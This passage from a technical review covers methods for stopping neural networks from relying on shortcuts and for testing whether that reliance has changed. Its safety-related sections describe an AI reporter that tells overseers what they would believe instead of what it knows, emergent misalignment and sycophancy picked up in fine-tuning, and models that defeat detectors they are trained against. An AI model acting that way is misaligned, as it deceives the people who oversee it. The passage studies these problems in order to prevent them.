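Networks trained without any added shortcut reached 75.1% on the images used for the dot and 78.9% on those used for the logo and watermark. The method recovered most of the loss from small marks, but much less of the loss from a watermark. In one test with dots, it worked best when the permitted area was about the size of the dot, which designers would not know for an unknown shortcut. The researchers had no clean test set for COVID-19 X-rays, so the only evidence that the method helped there is that the attribution maps moved from the corners towards the lungs. The method still cannot handle shortcuts that affect the whole image, such as a scanner's effects.

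Sometimes the shortcut matches the label in every training case, so neither reweighting the cases nor using a first model's mistakes can help. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method called SHIFT for this situation. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a language model's internal state into many components, most of them inactive at any time. The researchers find the components that most affect a classifier's answers, and a person inspects the texts that activate each one. If the person judges a component irrelevant to the task, the researchers set it to zero. They can also retrain the final layer on the same data.

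They tested SHIFT on classifiers that read short biographies and decided whether the person was a professor or a nurse. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women. In the classifier built on Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model, they found 46 influential components and judged 43 of them irrelevant. The test data had equal numbers of men and women in each profession, so if a classifier ignored gender, its answers would match the person's gender (professor for men, nurse for women) 50% of the time.

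| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.7% | 81.9% | 18.2% |
| Random components removed | 67.3% | 82.3% | 18.0% |
| Components judged irrelevant removed | 76.0% | 51.5% | 50.0% |
| The same, with the final layer retrained | 95.0% | 52.4% | 92.9% |
| Trained on balanced data | 95.0% | 50.6% | 93.1% |

SHIFT almost matched training on balanced data without using any balanced examples. Gender still predicted the label perfectly in the training data, but retraining did not bring the shortcut back because the components that carried it had been removed. The method relied on a person's judgement for the information that the training labels lacked, and it used no extra loss term.

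The test was favourable to SHIFT because the researchers knew that gender was the shortcut and biographies express it in recognisable words. SHIFT also needs a sparse autoencoder for the model, and it cannot remove a shortcut carried by a part of the internal state that the autoencoder does not capture. When the researchers tried to use individual neurons instead of the autoencoder's components, they could interpret almost none of the neurons. Even removing the neurons that most affected gender predictions on the balanced data left worst-group accuracy at 5.6%, because those neurons also helped identify the profession.

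## Auxiliary losses on the internal states of language models

SHIFT edits a classifier after training, once a person has found the components that carry the shortcut. Researchers have tried to shape a language model's internal state during training, so that its output depends on information they have chosen. An extra loss term can put that information in a known part of the internal state. Methods that supply information during training or redirect what the model learns provide the clearest evidence that training can also control how the model uses that information.

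### Training a model to report what it knows

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe an alignment problem that depends on which features a model relies on. They imagine an AI system guarding a diamond, which predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan and carries out the plan whose predicted video looks best to people. Under some plans, a thief takes the diamond while a tampered camera still shows it in place. To predict that video correctly, the system presumably has to represent the tampering, but people who see only the video won't know about it.

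Christiano and colleagues consider adding a second head, the reporter, which answers questions about the diamond from the system's internal state. People can train it only on cases where they know the answer, and two very different reporters would get all of those cases right. A direct translator finds the system's own representation of the diamond and translates it into human terms. A human simulator infers from the predicted video what a person watching it would believe. The two reporters disagree when the tampering would fool people, and in those cases nobody can supply a reliable label. Labelling mistakes would favour the human simulator, because it reproduces them.

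An extra loss term might break the tie:

L = L_answers + λR

If both reporters have the same L_answers, the one with the lower R has the lower total loss, however small λ is. Christiano and colleagues looked for an R that would always favour the direct translator. They tested each candidate by trying to describe a possible system for which it would fail.

One candidate loss penalises complexity. This could favour a translator, which needs only a dictionary from the system's concepts to human ones, over a human simulator, which has to contain a model of how people reason. But the dictionary may get longer as the system grows. If the system represents the room as atoms or fields, the rule for finding a diamond among them could be longer than a model of a person.

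Penalising computation time looks more promising. The system has already computed what is happening in the room, so a translator can look up the result, while a simulator has to reason from the video. But the lookup could take longer as the system grows, whereas the time a simulator needs to imitate a person stays fixed unless the training questions demand very hard reasoning. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that a clever choice of questions would give the translator a lasting advantage.

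They also considered penalising a reporter for using values that the system computes late. The system computes the predicted video last, so a simulator would seem to need later values than a translator. Their counterexample is a thief who first rigs the camera perfectly and steals the diamond later, if at all. Once the camera is rigged, the system can predict that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not whether it will be. A reporter penalised for using late values could therefore report what people will believe.

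Another option is to penalise reporters that work with many different systems, since a translator depends on the details of one system and a simulator needs only a video. But a simulator could check which system it is attached to and give nonsense answers for all the others, and this check is easy to add if the system is simple to describe. Penalising inconsistent answers across similar situations might also help, although a reporter could learn to look consistent to the people checking it. Christiano and colleagues call their argument against this consistency penalty far from watertight. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* considers rewarding reporters whose answers vary more. A simulator could earn that reward by using the system's internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the situations that fit the video.

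Because these counterexamples are imagined systems, they show only that none of the penalties is guaranteed to work, not that the penalties would fail in practice. Each penalty favors a property that an honest reporter is likely to have, such as speed, but a dishonest reporter can have it too. In 2021 Christiano estimated a roughly 50% chance that some training strategy would work even in the worst case.

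### Sixteen flags in Phi-3-Mini

Designers can also specify in advance where information should go. *Efficient Representations are Controllable Representations* (Ye and Cui, 2026) does this with Phi-3-Mini, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters. For each token, the model's 32 layers read and update a list of 3,072 numbers called the residual stream. Ye and Cui reserved 16 of these numbers as flags for five subjects: dogs, cats, animals, food and programming. Each flag was meant to be high when the text required knowledge of its subject and zero otherwise. The other 3,056 numbers stayed free, so the model could bypass the flags more easily than a concept-bottleneck language model can bypass its concepts.

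The training data were 50,000 synthetic texts, totaling about 100 million tokens. Other language models wrote the texts, each of which drew on a random subset of the five subjects. A text about the world's most popular pet could count as a dog text without containing the word "dog".

Training had two stages. In the first, Ye and Cui wrote the correct values into the flags at every layer while the model learned to predict the texts. In the second, they stopped supplying the values and trained the model to produce them itself, with the loss

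L = L_text + λₜ × average of (h − target)²

Here L_text is the usual loss for predicting the next token, h is the value of a flag, and the average is over all flags and layers. The weight λₜ rises during training.

In Ye and Cui's examples, the trained model sets the right flags at the right points in the text. They report that the flags are reliable from the fifth layer onwards. To test whether the model relies on the flags, they overwrote them at every layer while it was writing. When asked for a funny story, the model wrote about a dog if the animal and dog flags were on. With the animal flag on and the dog flag off, it wrote about owls and squirrels. With the animal, dog and programming flags all on, it wrote about a dog learning to code. When asked for its favourite animal with the animal flag off and the food flag on, it wrote about cooking.

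Ye and Cui then checked whether the model still encoded the subjects outside the flags. They trained linear probes on the tenth layer of both models, using all 3,072 numbers from the original model and only the 3,056 numbers that were not flags from the trained model.

| Subject | Original model | Trained model, without the flags |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 70.2% | 59.9% |
| Cats | 77.8% | 59.7% |
| Animals | 82.0% | 72.2% |
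| Food | 84.0% | 74.6% |
| Programming | 97.5% | 93.2% |
| Average of the five | 82.3% | 71.9% |
| Finance, which had no flag | 87.0% | 85.4% |

Their explanation for the drop is that once the flags reliably supply a feature, training gradually removes a second copy because it takes up space the model could use for something else. The flags also take up space, and perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 11.04 to 11.16 with 16 reserved numbers and to 12.22 with 128.

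### Whether the extra loss caused the reliance

Ye and Cui's first training stage directly rewarded the model for using the flags, and they describe that stage as building dependence. Yet they also argue that they rewarded the model only for writing correct flags, and that nothing in training required it to use them. If so, the result would contradict what happens with an ordinary second prediction task, which the main head can ignore. The labels apply to a whole text, so the injected flags can reveal what a reply will be about before the relevant words appear. Suppose a story is equally likely to turn to a dog or an owl. Without the flag, the best prediction has an average loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.69 on that word, and with the flag the loss can fall to zero. Training on the ordinary loss therefore teaches the model to use the flags before the auxiliary loss applies.

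Skipping that stage would show whether the auxiliary loss alone can create reliance, but Ye and Cui report no such experiment. They also report no model trained with only the first stage, and none trained on the same texts without flags. Their results therefore cannot separate the effect of the auxiliary loss from the effect of supplying the answers.

The probe results are also weaker because no model was trained without flags for comparison, so some of the 10.4-point drop may come from training on the artificial texts. The small drop for finance is evidence against a general loss of information, but finance is a single subject, and the texts were not built around it. The efficiency explanation is plausible, but much of the information survived outside the flags, especially for programming, so the model does not yet have to depend on them.

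Ye and Cui give examples of steering but no success rate over many prompts. They also did not compare these results with steering the original model by adding a subject's direction to its internal state. The examples are good evidence that this model relied on its flags for some prompts, but they are little evidence of how often it did so or how much the training improved on ordinary steering.

### Reserving a place for a concept

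Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, never injected the right answer, so their experiments are a cleaner test of loss terms, though on tiny networks. Each network compresses a colour into a list z of four or five numbers, scaled to length 1, and then reconstructs the colour from z. The core of the loss is

L = L_colour + λ_sep × average of (zᵢ · zⱼ)¹⁰⁰ + λ_red × (1 − z · v)

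The middle term keeps different colours apart. Two colours with a similarity zᵢ · zⱼ of 0.99 contribute 0.37, while two with a similarity of 0.9 contribute only 0.00003, so the term has little effect except on near-duplicates. The last term pulls examples labelled "red" towards a fixed direction v. Only about 83 of the 96,064 training examples had that label.

After training, Fraser and Wielopolski removed the red direction v from the compressed list z by subtracting (z · v)v. The reconstruction error for pure red rose from 0 to 0.28, close to the 0.25 expected if red became mid-grey, while the errors for lime, cyan and purple stayed at zero. But permanently deleting the weights for that direction damaged cyan as much as red. The loss had moved red towards the direction without keeping other colours off it, so the network also used it for cyan, red's opposite. Fraser and Wielopolski then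 added terms that pushed every colour away from the direction, most strongly early in training. With these terms, deleting the weights raised the error for red by 0.34 and left the error for cyan unchanged.

They chose the networks behind these figures from 60 training runs for their selectivity, and how selective deletion was varied considerably between runs. The design also helped, because the decoder receives only the four or five numbers and has no other source of information about red. A language model has thousands of numbers per token and can also retrieve information from earlier tokens. *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts*, a later summary of the work, lists as an open question whether such a model would bypass an anchored concept.

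Gradient routing also puts a concept in a chosen place, but it does so by controlling which parameters learn from which examples. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, replace a value a inside the network with

m a + (1 − m) stop(a)

where stop(a) equals a but blocks the gradient. The value passed forward is always a. With m = 1 the parameters that produced it learn from the example, and with m = 0 they receive no gradient through it.

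Cloud and colleagues applied such masks in a language model with 303 million parameters wherever the next word was "California". In layers 6 to 18, the masks let the gradient through only one dimension of the residual stream. The words most closely aligned with that dimension also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", so it came to represent more than "California". Adding to it steered the model towards writing about California, although the evidence for this again consists of examples.

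Their test on a small language model trained on children's stories is more rigorous. They added extra neurons, routed selected words from stories about forests and trees to them, and deleted the neurons after training. The loss on forest stories was then 1.91, compared with 1.47 for an ordinary model, and the loss on other stories was 1.67, compared with 1.59. Deleting the extra neurons from a control model trained without routing had a negligible effect. This control isolates the effect of the training method, which Ye and Cui's experiment does not do. When retrained on forest stories, the routed model relearned them almost as slowly as a model that had never seen any learned them.

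The separation was less clean in a model with 700 million parameters, where Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words related to virology. Deleting the target region raised the loss more on ordinary text (by 1.94) than on virology text (by 1.69). They then trained the model briefly on ordinary text to repair it, and on two virology documents to see whether the knowledge would return. After this training, the loss was still 0.18 higher on virology text and 0.03 higher on ordinary text than before the deletion.

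Routing a few words can affect a whole subject. Cloud and colleagues suggest this happens because, once a region has learned something useful, the model also uses it on related text, and the errors on that text train the region further. If this is right, designers would not have to label every relevant example. When only 60% of the forest stories had labels, routing still removed slightly more than leaving the labelled stories out of training (a loss of 1.53 against 1.49 after retraining). However, the results are sensitive to the method's many settings.

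*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies the idea to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own outputs. The model has two adapters, which are small sets of added weights. When the researchers detect unintended behaviour in an output, they train only one adapter on it and double that adapter's gradient to make up for the half they blocked. The model can then run with only the other adapter.

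### Supplying what the data would teach

Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, a 2026 essay from a company that studies how AI models work internally, argues that training methods should not fight the gradient. In its example, a model learns from maths solutions written in pirate slang. A designer who wants only the maths might remove the "pirate" direction from every gradient. According to the essay, this fails because using pirate slang still lowers the training loss, so the model learns another way to represent it. The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop* summarises the alternative as shaping the loss to reward learning what the designers want.

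The essay gives no measurements for the pirate example, but a toy model shows the logic. Let the output be a + b, where both parameters start at 0 and the target output is 1. If designers block all updates to a, training removes the error by raising b to 1. If they instead add a constant 1 to the output during training, the error is zero from the start and neither parameter changes. When they remove the constant after training, the output returns to 0. Gradient routing also raises b to 1, but its users have chosen b in advance and can delete it.

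Preventative steering, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2025, works like the added constant. Designers first compute a direction e for an unwanted trait, such as the average internal state under an "evil" prompt minus the average under a helpful one. During fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of data, they add this direction to the internal state h at one layer:

h̃ = h + αe

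where α sets the strength. The model already shows the trait, so the data put less pressure on its parameters to learn it. The designers then remove the added direction before anyone uses the model. Ye and Cui's first stage also supplied information from outside, but they went on to train the model to produce it.

In the same year, Casademunt and colleagues proposed concept ablation fine-tuning, which also adds no loss term. During fine-tuning, it removes the directions for an unwanted concept from both the forward computation and the gradient, so the model has to fit the data without them.

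Researchers often test these methods on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg et al., 2025) fine-tunes a seven-billion-parameter model on four such datasets, covering code, law, medicine and security, with the aim of teaching it the narrow task without the wider misbehaviour. The table shows the results averaged over the four datasets.

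| Training | Misaligned answers to general questions | Misaligned answers in the trained subject |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 18.8% | 35.7% |
| Penalty on changes to the internal state | 18.8% | 36.0% |
| Penalty on changes to the output | 1.6% | 19.2% |
| Preventative steering | 0.8% | 22.8% |
| Selected examples of good behaviour mixed in | 1.0% | 36.3% |

Preventative steering cut general misalignment by 96.6% on average, but the model also learned less of the narrow task. Mixing in well-chosen examples reduced misalignment almost as much without hindering learning of the task, and it needed only 5% more data. Each score comes from a single run.

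Preventative steering failed in reinforcement learning. Ordinary training raised a smaller model's accuracy on school maths problems from 66% to 91%. With steering, accuracy stayed at 66% or fell to 38%, depending on the steering strength. In reinforcement learning the model trains on its own outputs, so adding an evil direction also changes the data it learns from, which may explain the failure.

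*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan et al., 2026) compared methods in nine settings where the training data showed a wanted and an unwanted trait together. In one, the model should learn to answer in French without picking up general misalignment from dangerous advice about extreme sports. Preventative steering was among the best of the existing methods on average, while concept ablation fine-tuning had a worse trade-off between keeping the wanted trait and suppressing the unwanted one.

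A possible reason, suggested by the toy model, is that deleting a concept's directions leaves the error in place, so training can still push the model to learn the trait in another form. But Goodfire names concept ablation fine-tuning as an inspiration for its own methods, so Goodfire's principle does not neatly separate methods that work against the gradient from those that do not.

Riché and colleagues also tested a more direct way to supply a trait. They trained an adapter to produce the unwanted trait, kept it fixed while a second adapter learned from the mixed data, and then discarded the first adapter. The basic form of this method suppressed the unwanted trait more strongly than preventative steering but kept less of the wanted one. An adapter with random weights of the same overall size made no difference, and one trained on an unrelated trait worked much less well. These controls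 support the explanation that the model learns less of a trait when something else already supplies it. The confidence intervals for the averages are wide, so the size of the advantage over older methods is uncertain.

### Keeping the internal state close to the original

The penalty on changes to the internal state is the only method in Kaczér and colleagues' comparison that adds a loss on the model's representations, and it had almost no effect. They used

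L = L_text + λ‖x − x₀‖²

where x collects the fine-tuned model's internal states at every fifth layer and x₀ those of the original model on the same text. One possible reason for the failure is that this distance treats all directions alike. In a list of 3,000 numbers, changing every number by 0.1 costs 30, while changing a single number by 2 costs only 4. If a trait depends on a few directions, the model can acquire it cheaply while the penalty mostly restricts harmless changes.

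Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, in *Selective Generalization*, got better results from a similar penalty by applying it to different text. They compared internal states only on a small set of examples of good behaviour, leaving the model free to change on the task data. In one experiment, they trained a small model to find greatest common divisors. In some training examples, a user asked the model to confirm an answer, which was always correct. The model became better at maths but also sycophantic, agreeing with wrong answers even when it could give the right ones. The examples of good behaviour were conversations in which the assistant corrects a user's mistake about a capital city.

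Penalising changes to either the internal state or the output on these examples gave promising results. Gradient projection, which removes the part of each task gradient that lies along the gradient for the good examples, gave the best trade-off, but the results varied widely across six seeds. In a second experiment, on harmful medical advice, the output penalty was among the best methods. Adding about 300 good examples to the training data did not prevent the wider misalignment, unlike in Kaczér and colleagues' experiment, which used examples selected for the purpose. Good examples protected mainly against misbehaviour on related subjects.

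Azarbal and colleagues successfully used gradient projection to block a concept that their data did not require. Every user in the maths data was right, so a model could fit those data equally well with or without becoming sycophantic, and the projection only had to favour the non-sycophantic solution. In the pirate example, every solution that fits the data includes the slang. The success of gradient projection therefore need not conflict with Goodfire's claim that removing part of the gradient fails.

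### Rewards from a frozen copy

In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire also used probes to supply rewards. Training against a detector can make the detector unreliable without removing the behaviour it is meant to detect. They addressed this by running the probes on a frozen copy of the original model as it read the trained model's text. The scores don't depend directly on the trained model's internal state, so the model can improve them only by changing what it writes.

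Prasad and colleagues aimed to reduce hallucinations, or false claims, in long answers by Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro check claims with web search, and trained probes to predict its verdicts from Gemma's internal state. The probe for false claims reached an AUROC of 0.94 on held-out data. When this probe flagged a claim, the system prompted Gemma in a separate context to keep, retract or correct it. Two other probes scored the retractions and corrections. The reward was the corresponding probe's score multiplied by the original Gemma's ratings for legibility and relevance.

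The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%. Only 10 percentage points of this came from the trained model making fewer false claims on its own. Another 35 points came from inserting corrections as Gemma wrote its answer, which made the rest of the answer more accurate, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. With the untrained Gemma, the same monitoring and inserted corrections reduced hallucinations by roughly 31%. Much of the 58% reduction therefore depends on running the probes alongside the model, and the 10-point share better measures how training changed the model's unaided answers.

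That smaller improvement does not seem to come from the model saying less, because it made 63.4 checkable claims per answer after training, compared with 63.6 before. Its scores on standard benchmarks were mostly unchanged, though its score on one test of general knowledge fell from 69.2% to 67.2%. Scoring the first 300 training steps with the probes cost about $3,800, while Prasad and colleagues estimate that Gemini with web search would have cost about $344,000.

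The reward probes still worked after training. In a test with one seed, the system used them to choose the best of 32 attempted corrections, and its success rate was essentially the same whether the probes were applied to the trained model's internal state or the frozen copy's. This is encouraging for continued monitoring, but it does not show whether a tool used in training can also serve as an independent test. The main comparisons do not include a model rewarded through its own changing internal state, so they cannot show how much the frozen copy contributed.

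Gemma also encoded more about the quality of a correction than its stated ratings reflected. When the untrained model produced 256 candidate corrections for each error, choosing among them with the probes gave a success rate nearly 15 percentage points higher than asking Gemma to rate them. Training on rewards from the probes changed what the model wrote, but Prasad and colleagues say the mechanism remains unclear. It is not known whether the trained model's answers now depend more on its internal estimate of what is true.

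The researchers used Gemini's verdicts both to train the probes and to measure the final result, although they also checked many of the labels by hand. Like the reporter in the diamond example, the probes learned from cases that a grader could check, so their success does not show that they would flag a false claim that the grader would accept.

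## Testing whether reliance has changed

After training a model with an auxiliary objective, designers need to test whether it now relies on different features. The easiest checks mostly measure which features the model encodes, while a direct test of reliance requires changing a feature and comparing the outputs. The easy checks are still worth running first, because a bad result can rule out success before anyone builds the harder tests.

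### A low auxiliary loss

If an auxiliary head predicts the intended feature well on new data, the encoder probably supplies that feature, but the auxiliary loss doesn't measure whether the main head uses it. In the 90% and 95% example, the auxiliary loss was zero although the main head followed the shortcut. A low loss can also overstate how well the encoder represents the intended feature. Zech and colleagues' network, for instance, could predict an enlarged heart partly by recognising the hospital. Elazar and Goldberg found that an adversarial head can be reduced to guessing while the encoder still holds the feature that training was meant to remove.

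A high loss is more informative. If the head does no better than guessing, the feature is probably missing from the shared representation or hard to extract from it, and the main head is unlikely to be using it.

### Probes and their controls

A probe trained after the model has been trained doesn't depend on the auxiliary head, but a flexible probe with enough data can learn a task largely by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech. They also gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these random labels only by recognising each word and memorising its label. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real parts of speech minus its accuracy on the random ones.

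| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes look equally good on the real task, but the largest could have reached its score mostly by memorising. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4), perhaps because the first layer makes it easier to recognise individual words.

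*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need a control but objects to this one because it gives each word the same label everywhere, whereas a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. A probe does best on the control by memorising each word's label and guessing for new words, so the control is a poor imitation of grammar.

A better control tests for a specific way a probe could score well for the wrong reason. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether transplanting a language model's internal state from some point in its reasoning will let the model solve the task. States from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the labels only among states at the same position. All 50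 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average AUROC of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another. For the pneumonia data, the equivalent would be to shuffle the enlarged-heart labels within each hospital, and a probe that did no better than this control would have learned only to detect the hospital.

ShortKit-ML, a toolkit from Cajas and colleagues, compares the results of probes and other detectors to see whether they agree. They tested 12 detectors on artificial representations with a planted difference between two groups. Five flagged a small difference and eight flagged a large one. Three detectors flag even data with no difference, so at most two of the five responded to the small difference. Requiring at least seven detectors to agree removed the false alarms, but that rule can be too strict on real X-rays. For one encoder, only six of 13 detectors flagged patients'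 sex, although a probe predicted it almost perfectly. Probes missed race, which several other detectors flagged, so a failed probe is weak evidence that the information is absent.

### Attribution maps and unknown shortcuts

An attribution map tries to explain the model's output, so it is closer to a test of reliance than a probe is. In principle, it could also reveal a shortcut that nobody had thought of. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether it does.

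In one study, researchers trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. In some training sets, they marked every image of one class with a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They then tested directly whether the networks relied on the mark by adding it to clean images that the network had assigned to other classes. The answer had to change to the marked class more than 85% of the time for networks trained with the mark, and less than 10% of the time for networks trained without the marks.

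The researchers used a similarity score to compare maps. The score is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. The table gives the range of scores across four attribution methods for hand X-rays and the hospital tag.

| Maps compared | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Tag-reliant network on tagged images, against an ideal map that shows only the tag | 0.65 to 0.81 |
| Normal network on tagged images, against the same ideal map | 0.46 to 0.61 |
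| Tag-reliant network against normal network, both on untagged images | 0.35 to 0.75 |

The maps highlighted the tag when the network relied on it, but they also highlighted it considerably when the network did not. Guided backpropagation found the tag best but also gave the strongest false alarms. None of the methods reliably revealed reliance on the blurred background.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the last row that maps of untagged images do not reveal an unknown shortcut. Their scale counts 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, and three of the four methods scored in that range, so the two networks' maps differed. But a user with only one network has no normal network to compare it with, and the map of an untagged image cannot highlight a tag because the image has none.

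They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. When the classifier relied on a shortcut and participants had not been warned, the median rating was 3 for those shown any of three kinds of explanation and 4 for those shown none. Participants had some doubts but did not reject the model. Among those who knew about possible shortcuts, only the group shown the results of a concept test rejected it, with a median rating of 2. A concept test measures how strongly the model's answer responds to a concept the user named in advance.

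*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanation methods may be able to detect unknown shortcuts after all, and proposes a measure for comparing kinds of explanation. Maps can suggest features worth testing, as they did for DeGrave and colleagues' COVID-19 network. They are less useful for confirming that an auxiliary objective worked, since Viviano and colleagues found no positive relationship between well-placed maps and better predictions on real X-rays.

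### Test sets that break the shortcut

A test set in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label measures a model's behaviour, regardless of what happens inside the network. Such a test is necessary because models that perform equally well on an ordinary test set can behave very differently in use. D'Amour and colleagues illustrate this with a standard model of an epidemic. Early case counts determine only the growth rate, β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is how long a person stays infectious. A growth rate of 0.25 per day fits both β = 0.5 with D = 4 and β = 0.35 with D = 10, but about 15% of the population is infectious at the peak in the first case and about 36% in the second.

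They found the same problem in trained models. They built 1,000 genetic scores for predicting pressure inside the eye, each using different members of groups of closely correlated genetic variants. The scores did about equally well on British participants, but a score's rank on that group was barely related to its rank on other participants (a correlation of 0.135). Pairs of image classifiers that differed only in their random seed disagreed on 16% of standard test images and 51% of photographs showing objects in unusual settings. These figures fell to 6% and 25% for a larger model with far more pretraining data.

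Repeating the test over several seeds also helps to explain a failure. If every network fails in the same way, the training data probably favour the shortcut, as in the 90% and 95% example. If only some seeds fail, the data do not determine which feature the network relies on, and an extra loss term has a better chance of doing so.

A good score after the shift is harder to interpret than a bad one because it can come from something other than reduced reliance. The model may recognize the intended feature better, use another shortcut that still works, or have overcorrected. Testing at several strengths of association exposes overcorrection, because an overcorrected model's accuracy changes with the strength.

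A model can still rely on a shortcut even if its accuracy stays constant however often the shortcut matches the label. Suppose an image contains two intended features, each of which is right 90% of the time and independent of the other given the label. A network follows one feature when the shortcut indicates "yes" and the other when it indicates "no". The network is right 90% of the time regardless of how often the shortcut matches the label. Yet changing only the shortcut changes the network's answer whenever the two intended features disagree, which happens in 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of cases.

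### Changing one feature at a time

The paired-input test follows directly from the definition of reliance. Researchers make two versions of an input that differ in one feature and count how often the answer changes. In the 90% and 95% example, flipping the shortcut always changes the ordinary network's answer, and flipping the intended feature never does. The table shows the test's results for the networks discussed so far.

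| Network | Accuracy when the shortcut matches 95% | Accuracy when it matches 5% | Answers changed by flipping the shortcut | Answers changed by flipping the intended feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with or without a perfect auxiliary head | 95% | 5% | 100% | 0% |
| Trained on reweighted data | 90% | 90% | 0% | 100% |
| Forced to be independent of the shortcut, without reweighting | 54% | 92% | 42% | 58% |
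| Shortcut selects between two intended features | 90% | 90% | 18% | 100%, if both change |

The network with forced independence sometimes answers at random, so its figures are based on using the same random draw for both versions of an input. This network would rank first on a test set with the association reversed, even though the shortcut still affects 42% of its answers.

Counting how often a model's answer changes can miss weaker reliance on a feature. Flipping the intended feature never changes the ordinary network's answer, but it does change the network's confidence, so testers should also record probabilities.

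D'Amour and colleagues ran a test of this kind on 100 versions of BERT, made by fine-tuning each of five pretrained models 20 separate times to rate how similar two sentences are. Each version compared "a doctor is walking" with "a woman is walking" and with "a man is walking", and did the same for other professions. The researchers then correlated the difference between the two ratings with the share of women in each profession in the United States. The correlation ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7 across versions, while scores on the main task ranged only from 0.87 to 0.90. A paired test on one trained model therefore shows what that model relies on, but not what the training method usually produces.

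The test can mislead if the edit changes more than the intended feature. For example, pasting a cow onto sand may leave a visible outline, and a network that responds to the outline will seem to rely on the background. A useful control is a second edit of the same size that should not affect the prediction, like the random patches that DeGrave and colleagues swapped between X-rays. The testers also have to know which feature to change.

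### When nobody can edit the feature

In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) varied how strongly networks encode a patient's age and checked whether the networks' errors changed too. This method, which they call ShorT, doesn't require changing the patient's age on a chest X-ray, which no simple edit can do without changing something else.

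They trained networks to detect fluid around the lungs in the NIH chest X-rays and gave each network a second head that predicted age. They multiplied the age head's gradient by a factor before it reached the encoder. A positive factor gives an ordinary auxiliary task, a negative one gives gradient reversal, and zero removes the age head's influence. They trained networks with five seeds for each of 25 factors, 125 networks in total.

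To measure encoding, they froze each encoder and trained a linear probe to predict age. Guessing the average age for everyone gave a mean error of 13.6 years, while a network trained only to predict age reached 6.4 years. Networks trained only to detect fluid were in between, at 11.9 years.

To measure unfairness, they fitted one curve for how the chance of detecting real fluid changes with age and another for how the chance of a false alarm does. The unfairness measure is the average size of the two slopes:

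s = (|slope for detections| + |slope for false alarms|) / 2

A value of 0 means no trend with age. Over Δ years, performance changes by a factor of about e^(sΔ), so s = 0.01 corresponds to roughly 10.5% per decade. (Strictly, this is a change in odds.)

Brown and colleagues then correlated age encoding with unfairness across the networks, excluding those with an AUROC below 0.8. They repeated the experiment on two altered training sets. For the biased set, they dropped many older patients without fluid and younger patients with it. For the balanced set, they approximately matched the ages of patients with and without fluid.

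| Training data | Age gap between patients with and without fluid | Correlation ρ | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | −0.224 | 0.016 |
| Biased | 11.2 years | −0.668 | Below 0.001 |
| Balanced | Close to none | 0.116 | 0.22 |

The correlations use the probe's error, which is lower when a network encodes age more strongly. A negative ρ therefore means that networks that encoded age more strongly were less fair. The correlation was weak on the original data, strong on the biased data and not significant on the balanced data, which is the expected pattern if the method detects shortcuts.

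The amount of age information did not predict unfairness across datasets. Among networks whose probe error was between 8.5 and 9.5 years, unfairness averaged 0.0016 on the balanced data (a difference of about 1.6% per decade of age) and 0.0384 on the biased data (about 47% per decade). Much of the age information in these balanced networks probably came from the auxiliary head, since networks trained on the original data without its influence had probe errors near 12 years. If so, the extra task made the networks encode more age information, but their prediction errors remained almost unrelated to age.

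On the biased data, gradient reversal roughly halved unfairness and slightly lowered AUROC. Balancing the data worked better. The resulting networks were fairer than those trained on the original data and had practically the same AUROC (0.883 against 0.882).

The researchers also tested for reliance on race in networks that detect an enlarged heart, using CheXpert, a public collection of X-rays. They found a correlation of 0.469 between race encoding and unfairness. The correlation is positive because they measured encoding here by AUROC, which rises with the amount of information about race. Some of the networks were fairer than the original and just as accurate.

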